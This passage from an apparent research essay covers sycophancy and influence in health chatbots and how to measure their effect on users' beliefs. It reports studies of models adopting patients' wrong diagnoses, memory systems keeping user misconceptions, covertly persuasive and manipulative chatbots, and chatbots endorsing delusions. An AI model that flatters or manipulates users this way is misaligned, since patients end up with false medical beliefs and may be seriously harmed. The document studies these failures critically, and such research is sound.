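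Text that a chatbot retrieves or a user pastes in can also mislead it. In *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear*, Zuccon and Koopman (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT 100 yes-or-no questions about treatments, and it answered 80% correctly. For 35 of the questions, they added text from a web page that supported or opposed the treatment and told ChatGPT to consider its own knowledge as well. With the added text, it answered 63% correctly. The two figures cover different sets of questions, but about half of the errors with a web page were on questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly without one.

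Some questions contain a false assumption. A patient who doesn't know that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug might ask why one is safer than the other. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models 50 requests that treated two names for one drug as different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with every request, although earlier tests had shown they could match the names. When the researchers allowed the models to refuse and reminded them to recall facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and explained why.

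Training on 300 such requests also helped. GPT-4o-mini then rejected all of a new set about cancer drugs, up from 12%, but it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests. These models are now old, so the 100% rejection rate is a poor guide to current chatbots. The more lasting finding is that a model can have learned a fact and still fail to use it when the question assumes the opposite.

### When the user names a disease

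Many people already have a diagnosis in mind when they ask a chatbot about their health. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukemia. A chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his doctor's treatment would make his condition worse. His son asked two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of his cancer.

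Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models on 1,391 written cases to measure how often they adopt a patient's wrong diagnosis. Another model played the patient and described the case, and the tested model listed the five most likely diagnoses. Over three more messages, the patient insisted on a particular wrong disease without adding any symptoms. In 23.2% of conversations, that disease became the tested model's leading diagnosis.

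That average includes small, older models that few patients use. The table shows results for the two commercial models tested, the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT.

| Share of conversations | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient asks only practical questions: leading diagnosis changes | 8% | 20% | 16% |
| Patient expresses doubt but names no disease: leading diagnosis changes | 48% | 63% | 65% |
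| Patient names a plausible wrong disease: leading diagnosis changes | 30% | 42% | 53% |
| Patient names a plausible wrong disease: model adopts that disease | 11% | 16% | 32% |

Models changed their diagnoses more often when users expressed vague doubt than when users suggested a specific wrong disease. A model can check a named disease against the symptoms and reject it, but an objection without a reason suggests only that its answer was wrong. Asking "are you sure?" is a poor way to test a chatbot's diagnosis because, if the diagnosis changes, the patient can't tell whether the model found an error or just responded to the doubt.

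How the patient argued also made a difference. Models adopted the wrong diagnosis in 43% of conversations with a patient who claimed to have a rare illness and said doctors had dismissed them for years. The rate averaged between 13% and 22% for each of three other characters: an anxious person who had read about the disease online, someone who rejected a frightening diagnosis in favor of a milder one, and someone who said another AI had given a different answer.

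Giving in to patients made the models less accurate. On exam-style cases, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 43% to 31% when the patient pressed for a plausible but wrong disease. But all except one of the models were more likely to adopt the disease a patient suggested when it was correct than when it was wrong, though the difference was small for two of the older models. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted a disease that the researchers had made up, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 3% of conversations.

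Real patients may get different results. The models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and the simulated patients used clinical terms that few people know. The scoring also counts any change in the first diagnosis listed, even if the model only swaps its top two.

### Earlier messages in the conversation

A user can state a false belief at the start or bring it up after the chatbot has answered. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 1.2 million trials with 500 medical questions and five models. The models gave in to 2.5% of false claims in the first message and to 7.0% of those that followed an answer. The higher figure covers only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, so an inability to answer the questions can't explain it. However, an earlier study by Aaron Fanous's group used the same collection of questions and found that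 models gave in more often when the false claim came first. The effect of timing may therefore depend on the model or on how the user phrases the challenge.

Both rates are much lower than the 23.2% in Manoranjan's test. Ping's questions came from US government health websites and had settled answers, while a diagnosis requires choosing among several possibilities. Manoranjan's patients also repeated their claim over three messages. Ping and colleagues found that rates varied more between questions than between models, so an overall rate depends as much on the choice of questions as on the chatbot.

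Some of the simulated users also cited fake evidence, such as a made-up journal article. Citing several fake sources in the first message raised the rate at which the models gave in from 2.0% to 3.1%, but citing them after the model had answered lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the evidence more closely when it contradicted their own answer. A chatbot may therefore be less likely to back down when a patient disputes its answer by citing a web page, which may prompt it to check the claim, than when the patient just insists.

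Longer conversations can also increase the effect of wording. In Yun's experiment, opposite wording reduced agreement by 3.0 percentage points for single questions and by 7.7 points for four-message conversations. In those conversations, the user asked about a treatment, then mentioned a friend's experience with it, and finally announced a decision to take or avoid it.

### What a chatbot remembers

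In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how stored information about a user affects a model's answers. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted how often each model failed to suggest that the writer had done anything wrong. The models answered with no information about the student, with the two weeks of chats, or with a short memory profile based on those chats.

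| Model | Suggests no fault, without context | Change with full chats (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile drawn from earlier conversations increased agreement far more than the conversations themselves did. The prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalize the answer, which may account for some of the increase. GPT-5.1, the newest model, was unaffected, so memory doesn't have to make a chatbot more agreeable.

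In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, saved them in three commercial memory systems, and then asked a related multiple-choice question. When GPT-5.2 was given the full conversation, it switched 1.1% of its correct answers on science and medicine to the user's misconception. When it was given saved memories instead, it switched between 2.6% and 3.7%. On moral questions, the rate was 5.7% with the full conversation and between 18% and 41% with saved memories.

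The memory systems tend to save the user's claim and drop the chatbot's correction, which the researchers think is the main problem. A saved note might say that the user thinks her headaches come from a tumor, but not why this is unlikely. When the simulated user accepted the correction, far fewer answers switched to the misconception. But a worried person may not accept it, so the systems could be more likely to save her fear than the facts that should reduce it.

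None of these experiments gave a model a patient's medical records. Records should be less of a problem than memories of chats, because they mostly contain test results, prescriptions and clinicians' diagnoses. They can still mislead a chatbot if they include a diagnosis that a doctor later ruled out.

### Two people with the same headache

Suppose two healthy 30-year-olds tell a chatbot about a dull headache that has lasted two days. One adds that she is afraid it is a brain tumor, and the other adds that he has slept badly. The chatbot should respond to these details without letting them change its advice about whether the headache is dangerous.

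| Part of the answer | She fears a tumor | He slept badly | Should it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tumor | Very small | Very small | No |
| Questions about danger signs | Sudden onset, weakness, confusion, fever | The same | No |
| When to get care | Depends on her answers | Depends on his answers | No |
| Likely causes | Tension and other common causes; asks about sleep | Poor sleep and other common causes | Slightly |
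| Discussion of tumors | Says why one is unlikely and asks why she fears it | None, unless he reports a danger sign | Yes |

His poor sleep is a fact about his health that makes one common cause more likely. Her fear is weak evidence about her health, although whatever caused it may be stronger evidence. Suppose 1 in 4,000 people with a headache has a tumor, and those who do are twice as likely as the others to fear one because they have noticed other changes. Her chance would then be about 1 in 2,000, which is still very small. Asking what made her think of a tumor is more useful than adjusting the odds, since she may mention a seizure or just a video she watched.

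A chatbot can fail an anxious user by treating their fear as evidence of what is likely. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of someone who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A sycophantic model may list unlikely ways this could happen and then offer comfort, which treats the fear as reasonable. Overly cautious health answers can have a similar effect. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) warns that telling people to monitor themselves for very unlikely dangers can encourage compulsive checking.

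The man faces the opposite risk. If the chatbot accepts his explanation without asking questions, it may miss a danger sign, such as a headache that came on within seconds. Sycophancy can therefore cause false reassurance as well as false alarms. Trying to fix one could worsen the other, for example if the chatbot left out danger signs whenever a user seemed anxious.

A chatbot's memory could carry either mistake into later conversations. If the chatbot saves a note that the woman worries about tumors, it might mention tumors when she asks about eye strain a month later. If it saves a note that the man gets headaches when he is tired, it might dismiss a new kind of headache. Saving the date, the symptoms and the answers about danger signs would be more useful than saving either person's theory about the cause.

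### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared people who got advice about a personal conflict from a sycophantic chatbot with people who got it from a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often.

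In medicine, the equivalent would be an answer that leaves out other explanations for a symptom. A person who keeps seeking reassurance might also return more often to a chatbot that never challenges her. But these are guesses, because the study was about relationships, where a test can rarely show who was right.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of a chatbot, from objective to strongly sycophantic, in discussions of everyday topics. Participants rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. After talking to a chatbot, participants' confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the increase did not differ significantly between versions. Discussing an opinion may increase confidence whether or not the chatbot agrees, much as searching the web made people surer of their beliefs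 about treatments.

Other experiments suggest that a chatbot's agreement mainly keeps users' wrong beliefs from being corrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used chatbots to solve problems and rated their confidence in a set of statements before and afterwards. With the less sycophantic chatbot, more of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared people who talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite initial leanings closer together, while the sycophantic one had no clear effect.

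Agreement can also mislead someone who reasons carefully. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that she has lupus. She assumes that a chatbot will agree that she has it 80% of the time if she does and 20% of the time if she doesn't. If she treats each agreement as an independent opinion, the first raises her estimate to 31%, the second to 64% and the third to 88%. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she had lupus, its replies are not evidence and her estimate should have stayed at 10%.

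*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies this problem with simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic became convinced of false beliefs much less often than those who did not. Even so, sycophantic errors generally misled them more than errors unrelated to what they had said. Real people may benefit less from a warning. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which warnings changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them.

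### When adapting to the user helps

Search engines didn't know the user's age or medical history, which White and Horvitz saw as a weakness. A chatbot that treated everyone alike would have the same weakness. But chatbots can ask users about themselves, and asking made Breda and colleagues' chatbot more accurate.

Memory can also correct errors. When the simulated users in Bensal's test held correct beliefs, saved memories fixed about 40% of the science and medicine answers that the models had first got wrong. Forgetting can cause problems too. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study in which patients kept diaries of their chatbot use, one patient complained that the chatbot couldn't remember the previous day's question and often contradicted its own advice.

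Because these benefits come from facts about the user and the harm comes mostly from treating the user's opinion as a fact, a company could keep most of the benefit by having its chatbot save symptoms, medicines and test results, and record beliefs only with the evidence for and against them. Training the model on medical material may also help. In Manoranjan's test, a version of Google's Gemma trained this way changed its diagnosis in 48% of conversations about a plausible but wrong disease, compared with 79% for the original.

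### Does tailoring make a chatbot more persuasive?

Another worry is that a chatbot could use what it knows about people to change their minds, but so far tailoring arguments to the individual seems to add little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* attributes AI's persuasive power more to how developers train and instruct a model than to personalization. This fits the evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues that the amount of information matters most.

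In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the broader measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert argument.

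This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change people's politics in passing. Health is different because people raise the subject themselves, and someone with a chronic illness may raise it every day. They also want an answer, whereas participants in the covert group had not asked the chatbot to debate economic policy.

The covert chatbot also argued against people's views, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with them. If a chatbot agrees with a mistaken patient, her belief may hardly change, and the harm is that a more accurate answer could have corrected it.

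## How should a model's influence on beliefs be measured?

A chatbot has influenced someone's belief if she would have believed something else without it. Nobody can observe what she would have believed, so researchers have to estimate it from other people who used a different source or none. The search studies show how easily such estimates can be wrong. Averages masked changes in opposite directions, software missed most of the events it was meant to count, and in one trial about half of the comparison group had already searched the web.

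The strongest evidence would come from a randomized experiment in which people ask a chatbot about their own health and report their beliefs again weeks later. Records of real conversations can show how common a worrying pattern is, but they seldom include what users believed beforehand.

### Beliefs before and after

Suppose four people each say there is a 60% chance that garlic cures colds. They ask a chatbot and then answer again. Two now say 30%, one still says 60% and one says 90%. In the table, B₀ is a person's belief before the conversation, B₁ is the belief afterwards, and T is the answer that the best evidence supports, which is 0 in this example.

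| Quantity | Formula | Result for the four people |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one person's belief | B₁ − B₀ | −30, −30, 0, +30 |
| Distance from the truth (D) | Gap between B and T, ignoring its sign | 60 before; 30, 30, 60 and 90 after |
| Gain in accuracy | D₀ − D₁ | 7.5 on average |
| Net change | Average of B₁ − B₀ | −7.5 |
| Gross change | People whose belief moved ÷ all people | 75% |
| Effect of the chatbot | Net change with the chatbot − net change in the comparison arm | −2.5, if the comparison arm moved by −5 |

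A large change in belief can bring only a small gain in accuracy. If the evidence puts a man's chance of heart disease at 20% and a chatbot moves his estimate from 50% to 0%, his belief has changed by 50 points but is only 10 points more accurate, because he has gone from overestimating his risk by 30 points to underestimating it by 20.

Asking for a number captures more than asking for a decision. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out that someone can make the same decision after reading an AI's answer but be more or less confident in it. For rare illnesses, though, a scale from 0 to 100 is too coarse. If the chance that a headache comes from a brain tumor is 1 in 4,000, a well-informed person has to round it to 0. Researchers could instead ask how many of 10,000 people with the same headache have a tumor.

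Measuring gross change requires a comparison group as much as measuring net change does, because people rarely give the same number twice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, reports an average shift of 15.8 points, regardless of direction, in one experiment. But if each person's answers varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, two answers from the same person would differ by about 11 points on average without any influence.

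### When improvements and errors cancel out

Levine and Mehrotra asked 5,000 people to judge a written case before and after a web search, and published enough detail to separate net change from gross change.

| | Diagnosis | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 478 | 311 |
| Right before, wrong after | 268 | 329 |
| Net change in correct answers | +210 (4.2 points) | −18 (−0.4 points) |
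| Gross change | 746 (14.9%) | 640 (12.8%) |
| Share of wrong answers corrected | 19% | 24% |
| Share of right answers lost | 11% | 9% |

For triage, one person in eight switched between a right and a wrong answer after searching, but the switches largely cancelled out, so the net result suggests that searching had no effect. For diagnosis, more than one person was misled for every two who were corrected. A tool that corrected 210 people and misled nobody would have the same net result and be much safer. The gross figures probably undercount changes in belief, since they seem to leave out people who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another.

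The last two rows of the table show why the net result also depends on how many people start with the right answer. Participants corrected a larger share of their wrong triage decisions than of their wrong diagnoses. But about three quarters had initially chosen the right level of care, so there were far more right answers to lose. If the same two rates held in a group that began half right, triage would improve by about 8 points (0.5 × 24.4 − 0.5 × 8.8). A chatbot can therefore look helpful or useless depending on how hard the test cases are.

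Searching may not have caused all of these changes. Nearly equal numbers of people improved and got worse at triage, which could also happen if people answered inconsistently. A group that answered twice without searching would show how much of the 12.8% was due to inconsistency.

A group's average rating can also hide how far individual opinions move and whether they spread apart. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with one of six chatbots, most about policy proposals and a control group about travel. After the policy conversations, individual ratings of US political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale, and opinions spread slightly further apart. However, the increase in spread did not differ significantly from the control group's, so the policy discussion may not have caused it.

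### What automatic labels miss

No one can read a million conversations, so researchers use software to label them. The software that White and Horvitz used on search sessions about symptoms labeled 5.3% as escalations and 87.3% as "no change." The researchers then read 250 randomly chosen "no change" sessions and found an escalation in 31.4% of them. If that share holds for all such sessions, the escalation rate is:

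0.053 + 0.873 × 0.314 = 0.327, or 32.7%

The software had therefore caught only about one escalation in six. Most of the missed cases, 17% of the "no change" sessions, involved a link that was not on the software's list, such as the one between a rash and meningitis. In another 8% of those sessions, the person had searched for the illness before the symptom, and in 6% they had searched for both in the same query.

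The corrected figure is uncertain too. With only 250 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 38%. Some of the added cases are also debatable, because someone who looks up lupus and then fatigue may already have a diagnosis of lupus. Counting only the 17% gives a rate of about 20%, which is still nearly four times the original. The researchers read only "no change" sessions, so the correction doesn't remove escalations that the software counted by mistake.

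Researchers now often use language models as labelers. These make both kinds of error, missing real cases and flagging false ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the labeler catches, and specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a labeler with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 5% of conversations as having changed a user's belief. The true rate is (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%. With these error rates, the labeler overstates true rates below about 9% and understates those above it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends estimating the errors on a sample drawn the same way as the data, because a convenient set of test cases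 may be easier or harder to label.

Labeling errors distort a comparison most when they differ between the groups. People explain themselves in a conversation but type only a few words into a search engine, so a labeler might catch 80% of belief changes in chats and 50% in search logs. If 10% of people changed their minds in each group, the study would report 8% for chatbots and 5% for search. Correcting each group separately removes this bias but adds uncertainty. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points, which is too wide a range to tell which group was higher.

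### How many people it takes to find a rare harm

Suppose 5% of people who search the web come away with a dangerous false belief, and 6% of chatbot users do. Across a million users, that is 10,000 more people. The number of participants needed in each group to detect the difference is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. With rates of 5% and 6%:

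n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

To detect a rise in harmful cases from 5% to 6%, the study would need more than 16,000 people across two groups. By the same formula, a trial with about 100 people per group, like the waiting-room trial by Martin and colleagues, could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if the rate reached about 17%. If a labeler misses half of the harmful cases, the measured rates fall to 2.5% and 3%, and the study would need about 33,600 people in total.

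Choosing the right participants can greatly reduce the number needed. The overall rise from 5% to 6% might come entirely from users with high health anxiety. If they make up a tenth of all users, their rate would go from 5% to 15% while everyone else's stayed the same. A study of only these users would need about 140 per group. Researchers don't yet know whether the harm is concentrated like this, but recruiting many anxious people is an inexpensive way to find out.

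### Compared with what?

A comparison group reveals a tool's effect only if its members haven't used the tool. In the trial by Martin and colleagues, 45.7% of all patients had looked up their symptoms before arriving, including 49.5% of the group that did not search in the waiting room. If a first search has an effect of size E on people's diagnoses and a second adds nothing, the trial would measure:

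E × (1 − 0.495) ≈ 0.5 × E

Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The trial may have missed still more searching, because it recorded searches only on its own devices, not on patients' phones. Martin and colleagues found no sign that earlier searching changed the result, but with 300 patients they could easily have missed such a change.

The opposite problem arises when people are given a chatbot and don't use it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot and compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not, which measures the effect of offering the tool. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers divide that effect by the difference between the groups in the share of people who used it. If access improved accuracy by 3 points, and 60% of people with access and nobody without it used the chatbot, the effect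 on users would be about 5 points. Comparing only those who chose to use the chatbot with the group without access would be misleading, because people who choose to use it may be more worried or more comfortable with technology.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, asked 261 people whether a treatment works, such as traction for back pain. With ordinary links, 65.9% answered correctly, but only 43.2% did when the researchers put a deliberately wrong AI summary above the links. A chatbot whose users were right 55% of the time would look 11 points worse than search with ordinary links and 12 points better than search with the wrong summary. Real summaries are wrong much less often, so the gap in everyday use should be smaller. People were about equally confident with and without the wrong summary, so measuring their confidence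 would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

A study of current behavior should compare chatbots with current web search, including its AI summaries, and save every summary that appears. A group that sees only links would also be useful, mainly for comparison with older research.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar difficulty in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model argued for one option in a choice about public policy, investments or health, and the comparison group read cards that also favored one option. They counted how many people switched sides on a 0–100 scale and how many moved further in the direction they already leaned.

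The model had less effect, relative to the cards, on health choices than on the other two kinds of choice. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by other users. A chatbot that changes 30% of people's minds has a 10-point advantage over cards that change 20%, but none over cards that change 30%. The lower result for health is therefore weak evidence that people resist chatbots' health advice. The participants were also choosing between invented supplements, so there was no correct choice to move toward.

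### Real people, their own concerns, and time

Tests without people are poor substitutes for measuring beliefs, though they are cheap and companies can repeat them for every new model. Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users diagnosed written cases much less accurately than the chatbots did alone. They also compared the users' results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the model scored higher on the exam questions than its users did on the cases, and the exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did.

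Counting manipulative messages doesn't measure influence much better. In one version of their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they only gave it a side to argue for. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such a tactic in the first version and 8.8% in the second, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward the model's position. This is a correlation, and the model may have used more of these tactics on people who resisted. But a company that reduced manipulative messages could not assume it had reduced the model's influence.

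Participants should also ask about something that matters to them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) shows that researchers can do this on a large scale. They offered 5,960 US adults in the Google Health app one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a real upcoming appointment. People who used either of the two specially designed versions were more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. But they answered the survey right after the conversation, before the appointment, so it couldn't show whether they asked better questions. Because the comparison group also used a chatbot, the study also couldn't show how people would have prepared without one.

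Measuring beliefs only once, right after a conversation, can exaggerate or understate an effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debaters and canvassers, most of the AI's effect had disappeared five to ten months later. Small effects can also build up if people keep coming back. Suppose each weekly conversation moves a belief by s points, and a share r of any earlier shift survives until the next week. The total shift approaches:

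s ÷ (1 − r)

If each weekly conversation moves a belief by one point and 20% of the shift remains after each week, the total shift never exceeds 1.25 points, but if 80% remains, it approaches 5. Measuring a single session can't distinguish these cases, because both produce a one-point change.

Effects on behavior can also last for different lengths of time. In the months after the experiment in *Directional AI Advice*, diagnostic testing was still 1.6 percentage points higher among patients who had been given chatbot access, but an initial drop in their prescriptions had faded. A study that stopped after the first visit would have missed this difference.

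### A study of chatbots, search and neither

A better experiment would recruit adults with a current symptom that does not need emergency care. Participants could contact a clinician at any time, and the study would record when they did.

| Time | What participants do | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Complete a health anxiety questionnaire; half also state their beliefs | Likely causes, the chance of the illness they fear most, and how soon they think they need care |
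| First day | Use a chatbot, search the web or look nothing up, as randomly assigned | Conversations, searches, AI summaries and time spent |
| Right afterwards | State their beliefs and anxiety | Immediate change |
| Next day | Answer again | Whether relief or worry has lasted |
| Four and eight weeks | Answer again and report any care | Lasting beliefs, repeated questions and diagnoses |

Only half of the participants would state their beliefs at the start, because writing down an answer may make people reluctant to abandon it. If the chatbot had a larger effect on the other half, answering the first question probably made people less willing to change their minds. The group that looks nothing up would have to hold off for only one day, since few people with a worrying symptom would avoid the internet for weeks. After that, the study could compare only the chatbot and search groups. Researchers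 would ask people in both to keep using the tool they started with.

Independent doctors who didn't know which tool a person had used would judge the most likely causes and how soon the person should have sought care. Their judgment serves as T in the formulas. It will sometimes be wrong, but not in a way that favors one group.

Researchers could measure how much the chatbot adapts to what people already believe by making two copies of each participant's opening message that differ only in the stated belief, such as "I think this is a tumor" and "I think this is stress." They would send each copy to the model many times, to average out random variation, and compare the probability of a tumor given in its answers. An average of 2% for the first copy and 1% for the second would mean that the stated belief had doubled the model's estimate.

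That comparison measures the model's behavior but not its effect on users. To measure that effect, the software could remove the stated belief, but not the symptoms, from the messages of a random half of the chatbot group before they reach the model. If this half ended up with more accurate beliefs than the other half, the chatbot's responses to the other half's stated beliefs probably did harm. This half might instead end up with less accurate beliefs, because the chatbot can't correct a fear that has been removed from the message.

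To detect a three-point difference between groups on a 0–100 scale, assuming that changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, each group needs:

n = 2 × 7.85 × 20² ÷ 3² ≈ 700

If a third of participants drop out before the last follow-up, researchers should recruit about 1,050 per group, or 3,150 in total. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's eight-week experiment on political persuasion was about this size, so the plan is realistic. Half of the participants should have high health anxiety. That would leave about 350 anxious people per group at the end, enough to detect a difference of around four points among them. The researchers would report the anxious participants' results separately and give them less weight in the overall average, because anxious people would make up a much larger share of the study than of the public.

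A study of this size would still miss a rise in rare harms from 5% to 6%. Detecting that rise would take far more people, and few organizations other than the companies that run chatbots have access to that many.

### Measuring influence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study done mostly at Anthropic, is the largest attempt so far to find distorted beliefs in real conversations. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's view of reality. The "severe" label covered replies that confirmed a delusion or contained invented information.

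The researchers rated 0.076% of conversations as severe. In 0.048%, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Around 5% of health conversations had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, but that figure also includes conversations in which people left moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot, so it isn't a rate of false medical beliefs.

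Sharma and colleagues think the 0.048% is probably a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. But when something is this rare, even a very good labeler can produce mostly false alarms. If the larger model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure, rating a moderate case as severe counts as a success.

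Their study mainly measures what could have changed a belief, but users may ignore a wrong answer or misunderstand an accurate one. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure influence more directly by following people through long conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated 390,447 messages. A language model labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and the researchers tested whether the chatbot's and user's earlier messages together predicted the user's later ones better than the user's earlier messages alone did.

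A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fit the data much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first but faded faster. The chatbot's earlier delusional messages had the largest accumulated influence, because they made its later replies more likely to endorse delusions.

Prediction over time is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it doesn't prove cause. A worsening mental illness could make a person's messages more delusional and also lead the person to write things that draw delusional replies. Judged against human raters' labels, the software was wrong about roughly a third of the user messages it flagged as delusional, and it missed a fifth of the real cases. Correcting for both errors lowers the share of delusional user messages from 15.3% to about 12.8% (15.3 ×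 0.67 ÷ 0.80). Most importantly, many of these people came from a support group for those who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the results can't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

Mehta and colleagues say that an experiment would be the best test but would be unethical. It would be unethical to make a chatbot more likely to encourage delusions, but a company can randomly give some users a version it expects to be safer, as Google did when it assigned Fitbit users to different versions of its symptom chatbot. The company could then survey a random sample of consenting users about their beliefs before and after a health conversation, and again a month later. If beliefs became more accurate with the safer version than with the older one, the older one had been doing avoidable harm.

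Such short surveys would also be more useful than asking people whether a chatbot influenced them. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. That answer doesn't show the direction or size of the change, and people may not remember exactly what they thought before. Participants also rated some chatbots much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, although the researchers found no significant overall difference in the chatbots' effects on opinions.

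### Privacy and control of the records

The data that would reveal the most about influence are also the most private. Researchers need to link a person's conversations over weeks to recognize that she asks about the same lump every night. Sharma and colleagues could not have found such repetition because, to protect privacy, they analyzed each conversation separately and read only summaries of groups of similar ones. Mehta and colleagues could follow individuals because the participants had agreed to donate their records. Mehta's team plans to publish the labels but not the text, which protects the donors but prevents others from checking whether the labels are right.

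Company records also cover only one product. White and Horvitz got broader data from a browser toolbar, which recorded searches on Google and Yahoo as well as Microsoft's own engine. A similar tool today could show when someone asks a chatbot about a symptom and then checks the answer on the web. It would still miss conversations on other devices and anything a doctor said. It would also collect very sensitive information, so participants should be able to pause it and delete their records.

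Companies studying their own products, including Anthropic and Microsoft, do much of the research that uses large sets of user records. A company decides which questions to ask and can stop a study whose early results look bad. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Anthropic has published findings that were unflattering to Claude. Outside researchers could reduce the problem by choosing the measures in advance and running their analysis on the company's computers, where the conversations would stay. They would need a guarantee that they could publish the result.

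### Telling learning from harmful influence

A large change in belief can be good, as when someone who thinks that antibiotics cure colds changes her mind after a good answer. When the truth is known, researchers can measure gain in accuracy to separate helpful changes from harmful ones, but this doesn't show how a chatbot produced them. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people evidence they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. Frightening a man into a screening test he needs is a bad method even though it improves the outcome. A good method can also leave him with a false belief, for example if the chatbot honestly explains a study later found to be wrong.

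Researchers can partly separate the two by testing whether a chatbot moves people equally toward true and false claims. Suppose its arguments raise belief in true claims by 8 points and belief in false claims by 6. The 2-point difference is the part of its influence that depends on the truth. The other 6 points would occur whether or not the claim was true, which means that users are relying on the chatbot to be right. Such an experiment should use harmless claims and correct the false ones before participants leave.

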